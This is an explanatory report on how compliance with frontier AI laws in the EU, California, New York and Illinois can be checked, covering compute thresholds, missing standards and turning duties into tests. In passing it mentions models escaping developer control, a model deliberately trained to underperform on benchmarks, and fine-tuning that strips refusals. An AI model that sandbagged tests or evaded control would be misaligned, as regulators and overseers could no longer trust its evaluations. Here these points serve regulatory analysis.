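# Checking and Enforcing Compliance with AI Model Rules Without Agreed Technical Thresholds or Established Oversight Bodies

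## What the rules require and what is missing

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can do many different tasks, so their developers cannot foresee every use. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California passed a law on the most capable models, which it calls "frontier models", in September 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. The state laws aim to prevent a few very bad outcomes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The EU law covers a wider class of "systemic risks", including harm to public health and fundamental rights.

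Checking compliance means finding out whether a developer did what these laws require, and enforcement is what an authority does if the developer did not. In older fields such as medical devices, both depend on a measurable threshold that separates a pass from a fail, and on an experienced body that takes the measurement or oversees it. For AI models, such thresholds mostly do not exist and the bodies are new. This is a bigger problem for some duties than for others, because some do not need a threshold.

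### Three kinds of duty

A checker may have to establish that a developer disclosed something, followed its own plan, or achieved a result.

Disclosure rules are the easiest to check. California's SB 53 requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in an online archive of AI laws, lists further items for the largest developers: summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Anyone with a web browser can check most of this by seeing whether the report is published and covers the listed items. This does not show whether the report is true. Even proving a claim false does not by itself show a breach, because SB 53 forbids materially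 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Missing incident reports are also hard to detect, because a checker may not know that the incident happened.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to write and comply with a safety framework, a document setting out which severe risks they test for and what they do about them. Checking compliance therefore means comparing a developer's conduct with its own framework. If the developer promises an outside test before every release, the checker needs proof that the test took place, but almost any conduct satisfies a promise to consider outside testing where appropriate. The framework must also describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the statute gives no values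 for them, so each developer chooses its own. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded a little more strictly than California's law. It requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording might give an authority grounds to reject a vague framework, but this is untested because the law does not apply until January 2027.

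The hardest duties to check are those that require a result. The main example is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 55*), they must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A regulator cannot tell from complete paperwork alone whether a developer has done this. Two competent experts could disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even with the same model and test results, and the Act sets no numerical threshold to resolve the disagreement. Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate their models under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which assumes that such protocols exist.

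New York's legislature passed a duty tied to results and later removed it. Its 2025 bill would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but in her accompanying memorandum she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, contains no such ban. The California and New York legislatures both wrote that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but they put this in their introductory findings, where it creates no duty.

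One argument for this restraint is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, which is why John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues for starting with compulsory transparency. This is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, which a legislature may take years to amend, but a weaker reason to stop an agency from setting a score and revising it. The restraint also leaves the second kind of check, which compares a company's conduct with its own framework, only as strong as the framework the company chooses to write.

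### The four laws

The three state laws share most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as one template with local additions, the largest being the yearly independent audit that only Illinois requires. All three define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and reserve most duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act's computation threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act also has some lighter duties for every general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares the state laws' start dates most clearly.

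| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models "with systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP) | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, adequate cybersecurity | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
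| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send summaries of risk assessments for internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (receives reports); Attorney General (sues) |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; also file a statement of ownership and contacts | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
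| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted; ownership statement from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

In December 2026, a checker can apply two of the four laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement and its duty to write and follow a framework begin a year later. Until then, a developer operating in Illinois will have to file its ownership statement and report incidents there. In practice the gap may be small, because a developer of this size will almost certainly already need a framework under California and New York law. DLA Piper points out that state transparency rules can have national effects, since anyone anywhere can read what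 a developer publishes to comply with one of them.

### How the pieces fit together for an ordinary product

The regulation of pharmacy COVID-19 tests is an example of a mature system. The law requires in general terms that a kit be safe and perform well enough for its purpose, and a technical specification turns that requirement into numbers. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a specification that the European Commission wrote for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV or COVID-19. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds that the test must exceed. A laboratory runs the experiments, and an authority, or a certification body that answers to one, reviews the results and can keep a failing kit off the market.

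Each party in this arrangement has a narrow job, so the laboratory does not decide how many missed infections society should tolerate, and the authority does not have to design an experiment. A second laboratory that repeats the work should get roughly the same answer. The manufacturer knows before it starts what it must show.

AI models are subject to law, but the law doesn't specify how to test whether they comply. No legal text sets how many times a tester should try to get weapons instructions out of a model, how skilled the tester should be, or how many successful attempts mean the model has failed. Companies and government institutes do test models, but without a binding method, two of them can test the same model differently and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. The enforcing authority then has no agreed way to interpret the results.

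Pouget and Zuhdi give technical reasons for the gap. Engineers can break conventional software into simple components, check each one in isolation and then validate the combination, but they cannot divide a machine-learning system this way. Pouget and Zuhdi compare such a system to a human body rather than an engine, because nobody designed its inner workings by hand. A tester has to learn about it by observing what it does, and good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in situations the tests left out. The main international standard for safety-related software even recommended against using AI in safety-critical systems, because its functions are so hard to verify piece by piece. When the Commission's research body, the Joint Research Centre, assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor.

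It is also unclear who has the right to set the threshold. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the European standards bodies were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret legislation. Consumer and civil-rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi proposed that the Commission set these levels, as it had for medical tests. It might decide, for instance, that a consistent 20 percent disparity between the scores of protected groups in a job-evaluation system calls for further investigation, and set a much lower figure for a system that controls access to medical care. They were writing in March 2024 about specific uses of AI such as hiring, not about catastrophic risk, but the same question arises for both. Better measurement can show how often a model's safeguards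 fail, but someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

### The European standards delay

The EU usually clarifies a vague legal duty through a harmonised standard, which translates the duty into specific technical requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards sets out the steps. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. Their committees, made up of experts from industry, academia and civil society, draft and publish the standard. The Commission then reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

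That citation creates a legal presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the standard is treated as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Without a standard, the developer has to persuade the authority that it complies. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and the presumption is limited to what the standard covers, so a standard on record-keeping gives no protection on cybersecurity. *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, on ai-act-law.eu, makes the presumption available to general-purpose models as well as "high-risk" AI systems.

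High-risk systems are AI products for particular sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. These systems are distinct from frontier models, but the Commission has requested standards only for the high-risk part of the AI Act, so that part provides the only evidence of how long the standards process takes.

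The standards have taken much longer than planned. The Commission requested them in May 2023, while the Act was still a draft, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, but the standards organisations missed both deadlines. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. By then only one standard had appeared, earlier that month, and the rest were still in development.

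The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The only one published so far covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its procedures for building and monitoring AI systems. It may have come first partly because an auditor can check procedures without measuring what a system does. An international standard for AI management already existed, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act and asked for a new one. The presumption of conformity begins only when the new standard is cited in the Official Journal, not when it is published.

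In the meantime, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the AI Act's rules. According to its opening recitals, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late, as were the authorities and certification arrangements that member states had to set up. Under the original timetable, every rule of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside already regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

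As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament timeline. Lawmakers treated missing standards as a reason to delay the other set of duties, but they gave developers of general-purpose models no comparable postponement. Those developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026.

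The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose models can use to demonstrate compliance, is meant to stand in for the missing harmonised standard. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but it carries no presumption of conformity. Article 55 lets developers rely on such a code until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the article does not define "adequate".

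The first standard for high-risk systems took about 41 months from the original request. At that pace, a request for general-purpose models in January 2027 would produce its first standard around mid-2030. This is a crude estimate from a single case. The work could go faster because the committees now have some practice, or slower because general-purpose models change more quickly than high-risk systems such as exam-scoring software. Either way, the AI Office will be enforcing Article 55 without a harmonised standard for some time.

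### Are there really no thresholds and no oversight bodies?

AI rules have some thresholds and some oversight bodies, though the gap is larger for thresholds.

Coverage depends on numerical thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU, and of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed types. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. These definitions specify the size of the harm but not its probability, so a foreseeable risk could be one in a hundred or one in a million. They also don't specify any test result that would show that a model poses such a risk.

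None of the four laws contains an agreed risk threshold, a measured level of capability or danger at which every developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. The state laws have each developer set its own, so two companies could get the same result on the same test, one could treat it as a warning and the other as a pass, and both could be complying with the law.

All four jurisdictions have authorities to oversee the rules. The European Commission established the AI Office by a decision of January 2024. California and Illinois gave the work to existing emergency-management agencies, and New York's law creates an office inside its financial regulator, funded by charges on large developers. None has much of a record yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due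 in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

The offices' powers also match the kinds of duty the laws impose. California's office must set up a channel for incident reports and review them, but SB 53 gives it no express power to examine a model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". That review concerns which models and developers the law covers, not how much risk is acceptable. New York's office has the most discretion because it can make rules to implement the law, a power that the law firm Wiley also highlights in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statute's examples of what the office might add all concern information, such as details after an incident or having developers send their frameworks directly to the office. The office could probably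 use that power to demand clearer frameworks. It is much less certain that the office could set a maximum level of risk, because the legislature removed its own version of that duty from the bill.

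## Deciding which models a rule covers

An authority has to know whether a rule applies to a developer before it can check whether the developer complied. The EU and the three US states decide this mainly by the amount of computation used in training. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment takes a predictable number of operations, so the developer can calculate the total.

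### Why legislators count computation

Developers know roughly how much computation a model will use before they train it, because they have to reserve the chips and money in advance. A rule based on computation can therefore apply before release, or even before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects developers that can afford to comply.

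The figure also has to correspond at least roughly to capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce results for 231 language models, in which those trained with more computation were generally better at predicting the next word in a text, the task that initial training optimises. Computation is a much poorer guide to how well a model will do at any particular task.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do just one thing. The EU presumes that models above a second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore classes them as posing systemic risk. The guidelines do not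 bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The US state figure of 10²⁶ FLOP matches one in a 2023 presidential order on AI, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Legislators have changed the accompanying financial test more often. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 used the developer's revenue instead, and its sponsors raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, according to a later California Assembly analysis. New York's original act also used training costs, but the 2026 amendment replaced them with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

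Revenue is easy to check from accounts, but it is a poor measure of a developer's resources. The test in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, uses gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. A laboratory with billions in investment and few customers could train the world's most capable model and still not count as a "large" developer, so it would not need a safety framework.

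### One model, counted two ways

Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹), trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³), which are words or fragments of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token:

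6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer can also start from its hardware. Suppose it used 20,000 chips for 52 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never reach their peak on average. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for this utilisation rate. At 40 percent, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is:

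20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (52 × 86,400) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is well over the EU threshold but at only about a third of the US state threshold. Its developer has the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, but this model does not bring the developer under the California, New York or Illinois law, however high the company's revenue.

This result would hold at any utilisation from 20 to 60 percent, because the total would be between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still between the two thresholds. If the same chips ran for 120 days, however, the total would be 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and 1.04 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent, and the state laws would apply only to the second. Assuming the wrong peak speed can cause a larger error, because chips typically work about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16.

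Real estimates agree less closely than these. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The European Commission instead lets developers choose a method, if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10²⁵ and was over the threshold.

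### What goes into the total

Leaving out whole stages of training can cause much larger errors than using the wrong utilisation rate. The table compares the Commission's guidelines, the Joint Research Centre study's proposal and the wording of California's law.

| Computation used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California SB 53 (AGORA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Count | Count | Count |
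| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model from which this one learns | Leave out | Leave out, but count running the larger model during training | Not mentioned |
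| Experiments and abandoned runs | Leave out if they yielded only lessons for staff | Leave out | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is material that an AI model has produced for training. Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical model's training data, or 3 × 10¹² tokens, came from an unreleased model of the same size, and the developer kept one sample in ten. Generating all 3 × 10¹³ tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, adds 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the developer also spent 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results.

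Under the EU guidelines, the total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the figure for the original run. In California, whether the law covers the model depends on how a court reads SB 53. The model is over the 10²⁶ threshold if the compute used to generate data counts; otherwise the total is 8.6 × 10²⁵ and the law does not apply. The statute states only that the total "shall include" the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which permits either reading.

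Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data out of a model's total, because such data resembles any other dataset and an auditor often can't tell which model produced it or how many samples the developer threw away. However, the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission compromises by exempting only data that is public. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors could then use it too.

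Training computation also needs a careful definition for reinforcement learning, because a model's attempts at a task can take more computation than the adjustments that follow. Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning step would leave out more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues conclude that the attempts should count, since they depend on the model being trained and are of little use to other models.

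The argument for leaving out failed experiments is that they improve a model only through what the staff learn from them. Leaving them out keeps the figure comparable between developers, but the total can then be far below what a company spent on getting the model to work.

### When another firm changes the model

Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. When a developer modifies its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the modified version only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rule of thumb that a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training computation.

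The hypothetical model's original run used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Modifiers often don't know the original figure, though. If the developer hasn't disclosed it and the modifier can't estimate it, the modifier has to use a third of the EU threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is almost four times lower. A firm that exceeds its threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission. If the model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the firm has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

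Few firms come near these figures, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) describe a more typical example, an IT company that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 using only custom instructions and access to clients' documents. The company concluded that it had not become responsible for the model. Endal and colleagues, who are compliance professionals, object that the one-third rule is hard for modifiers to apply and can miss important changes that use little compute, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. The Commission can still pursue such changes because the rule is only indicative, but it would have to show that they were significant without relying on a numerical threshold.

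California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a firm that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model is probably not one. The vetoed SB 1047 explicitly covered fine-tuned versions of large models once the fine-tuning took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Notifying the authority

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that it will be met. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the two weeks can start before the model exists. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring, since later training may push the total above it.

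Erben and colleagues compared six possible moments for notification, ranging from the planning of the data centre, up to a year ahead, to the end of training. They favoured notification when the developer commits its chips to the final run, a few days to two weeks before it starts. The estimate is reliable by then and the developer has not yet used most of the computation, but the regulator gets little time to prepare and has no model to test. Some developers may also move to continuous training, which has no single starting point.

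The developer can argue in its notice that the model should not count as posing systemic risk. It must prove that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, for example with benchmark results or forecasts. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the duties exist to ensure that developers assess and maintain those safeguards. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The developer of the hypothetical model might have a good case in December 2026, when a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

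SB 53 has no equivalent notice. A developer works out for itself whether the law covers it, and an authority that sees no published framework has to find out whether the developer broke the law or was never subject to it.

### Checking a declared figure

A developer trying to avoid the rules could declare too low a compute figure or not declare the model at all. The easiest way to check a declared figure is to compare it with other facts about the training run. Suppose the hypothetical model's developer declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the original run, just under the EU threshold, but admitted to using 20,000 chips for 52 days. That would imply a utilisation rate of 10 percent, when the usual range starts at 20 percent, and the AI Office could ask why. It could also compare the figure with the parameter and token counts, or with the electricity used. Erben and colleagues consider a tenfold mismatch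 evidence of non-compliance, while honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

This check relies mostly on the developer's own information, so a developer that falsified all of it consistently could pass. Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, because they record how many chips each customer used and for how long. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as the cloud company. A developer could also split the work among several cloud companies. Erben and colleagues found the legal basis for demanding such records unclear and suggested that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures.

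Undeclared models are harder to find, because the regulator has no figure to test. Cloud companies could be required to identify their largest customers, as banks are under money-laundering rules, and regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters. Employees could report violations, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them. A regulator could also use benchmark scores, since a model that scores much higher than its declared computation would predict may have used more computation than declared. This would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because a better training method could also explain the high scores. Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology did not exist when they wrote.

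These methods can probably catch large discrepancies at well-known companies. They are much weaker for a model just below the threshold, or for a developer that uses its own data centre abroad and is willing to lie.

### What the count misses

A model can be more capable than its training computation suggests, even when that figure is accurate. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". A student with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher were the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model and generated a tenth of those tokens, this would add only 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission leaves out the teacher's own training, so the student would be at less than half the EU threshold, yet it might have learned much of what the teacher can do. New York's original act covered students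 of frontier models regardless of their own training computation, but the legislature removed that clause in the 2026 amendment.

Better algorithms and data have a similar effect. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, extra training raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent, using only about 2 percent as much computation as the original training. Small models trained this way still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, so size still seems to matter. But the study shows that a developer can add a particular skill with little extra computation, and a particular skill may be what makes a model dangerous.

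A model can also become more capable after training. If it reasons for longer before answering, or generates many answers and picks the best, it can solve problems it would otherwise fail. Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used for this from the total because customers often control it, but they count it when the developer uses the same techniques during training. The total at notification can therefore stay the same while the model's practical abilities grow.

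The threshold also catches models that may no longer deserve attention. Between 2018 and 2024, the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. If that pace continued, a threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would have to rise to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ by 2026 to keep up with the leading models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. However, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

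*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a Californian bill introduced on 7 December 2026, AB 1, would instead lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵. The two proposals suit different aims, and a single threshold cannot serve both for long. To get early warning of new abilities, a regulator should raise the threshold as the leading models grow. But covering every model able to help with, say, a biological weapon means lowering it, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability.

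### The case for a first filter, and the alternatives

Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism, including Sara Hooker's argument that the link between computation and capability is becoming less predictable. They answer that the threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that the authority can correct the mistakes. This is a good defence of the EU's system, where a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can both change the threshold without a new act of parliament and designate models below it. The defence is weaker for California's SB 53, which provides no way to add a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its sponsors removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, which leaves only the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations.

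Regulators could instead measure capability directly with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. This would catch a capable student model that a computation threshold would miss. But a developer can run a benchmark only after training, scores vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly. These weaknesses matter more when the test decides whether the law applies, because a developer then has a strong reason to want a low score.

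The number of users is a better guide to some of the EU's systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights, because those risks grow as more people rely on a model. It is a poor guide to weapons risks, since one user may be enough to cause the harm, and it is unknown before release. Counting users also misses models that a developer uses only internally, even though SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

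A spending test can apply to a single model or a whole company. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at roughly $7 million, but the price of computation falls every year and there is no agreed way to count salaries and failed experiments. New York's original act combined the two tests, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total. A developer can't escape a company-wide test by splitting its work among several smaller models. Legislators could base such a test on total research spending, which would also cover well-funded laboratories that the present revenue test misses because they have few customers.

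According to AGORA's text of SB 53, when the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it should favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Computation meets these criteria better than capability or user numbers, so the review is more likely to recommend a different computation threshold than a different kind of test.

Designation by the authority is the most flexible option, and the EU already has it as a supplement. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. But designation is slow, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The Commission also has to know that the model exists and conclude that its capabilities or impact are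 equivalent to those of the most advanced models. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it had not yet specified the tools and methods for measuring such capabilities.

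## Turning a legal duty into a test

Before anyone can check compliance with a duty such as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", someone has to turn it into a specific claim about the model, choose an indicator relevant to that claim, specify how to measure the indicator, and set a threshold for passing. The developer then has to keep enough evidence for someone else to check the result.

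### From duty to test, step by step

The table shows each step for the risk that a model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. This risk is a useful example because all four laws cover it in some form. The people, times and percentages are invented.

| Step | Example | Is there an agreed answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Reduce the risk that the model helps carry out a serious cyberattack | Partly: the laws differ on which attacks count |
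| Specific claim | With its safeguards on, the model does not enable a person with ordinary computing skills to break into a well-defended company network | No: no law names the attacker or the target |
| Indicator | How much more often people complete a simulated attack with the model than without it | No: the EU Code of Practice lists several kinds of test without choosing one |
| Test procedure | 40 volunteers, half of them with the model, spend a week each on an isolated copy of a network | Partly: the Code sets general conditions but no number of people, tasks or attempts |
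| Threshold | Hold back the release if the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more | No: each developer sets its own |
| Evidence to keep | Test plan, model version, full logs, reasons for the decision | Partly: the Code lists what to report, while the state laws mostly ask for summaries |

Rules differ on what counts as a cyber risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". California's SB 53, in AGORA's text, counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that coaches a criminal group through a large attack step by step falls within the European wording but probably outside the Californian one. A developer subject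 to both may need to test both what the model can do alone and how much it helps human attackers.

The claim needs a baseline as well as an attacker and a target, because a model adds little risk if people could already do the same without it. It is unclear whether that baseline should include other AI models. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model's answers on the grounds that a rival's model gives similar ones. The EU Code is more lenient, and lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out.

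The easiest indicator to measure is the share of simulated attack tasks that the model completes alone. This fits California's definition, but it can miss a model that performs poorly alone but gives excellent advice. A trial comparing how people perform with and without the model is closer to the European wording, but it takes much longer and the result depends on who takes part. Neither method measures how easily an attacker could bypass the safeguards unless the testers also try to bypass them.

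The Code is more specific about procedure. Testers should have a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in the scenario. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but it doesn't set the number of attempts, which alone can determine the result. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 2 percent of independent attempts. A tester who tries once has a 98 percent chance of seeing it fail. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, and over 200 attempts it is about 98 percent. Even without any statistical error in the measurement, the right number of attempts would depend on how many times a real attacker could try.

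AIGI (2025), the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, values the threshold step because it "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". The risk depends on the number of attackers as well as the test result. If the model raises the success rate from 5 to 15 percent, 1,000 people attempting such an attack each year would cause 100 more break-ins, while 20 people would cause two more. Setting a threshold on the test score therefore requires a guess about the number of attackers and a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

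Evidence is the least controversial step. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request. Random selection matters because a developer could otherwise send only reassuring examples. Logs of failed and abandoned runs also matter, because five samples will rarely reveal that a developer repeated a test until it liked the result.

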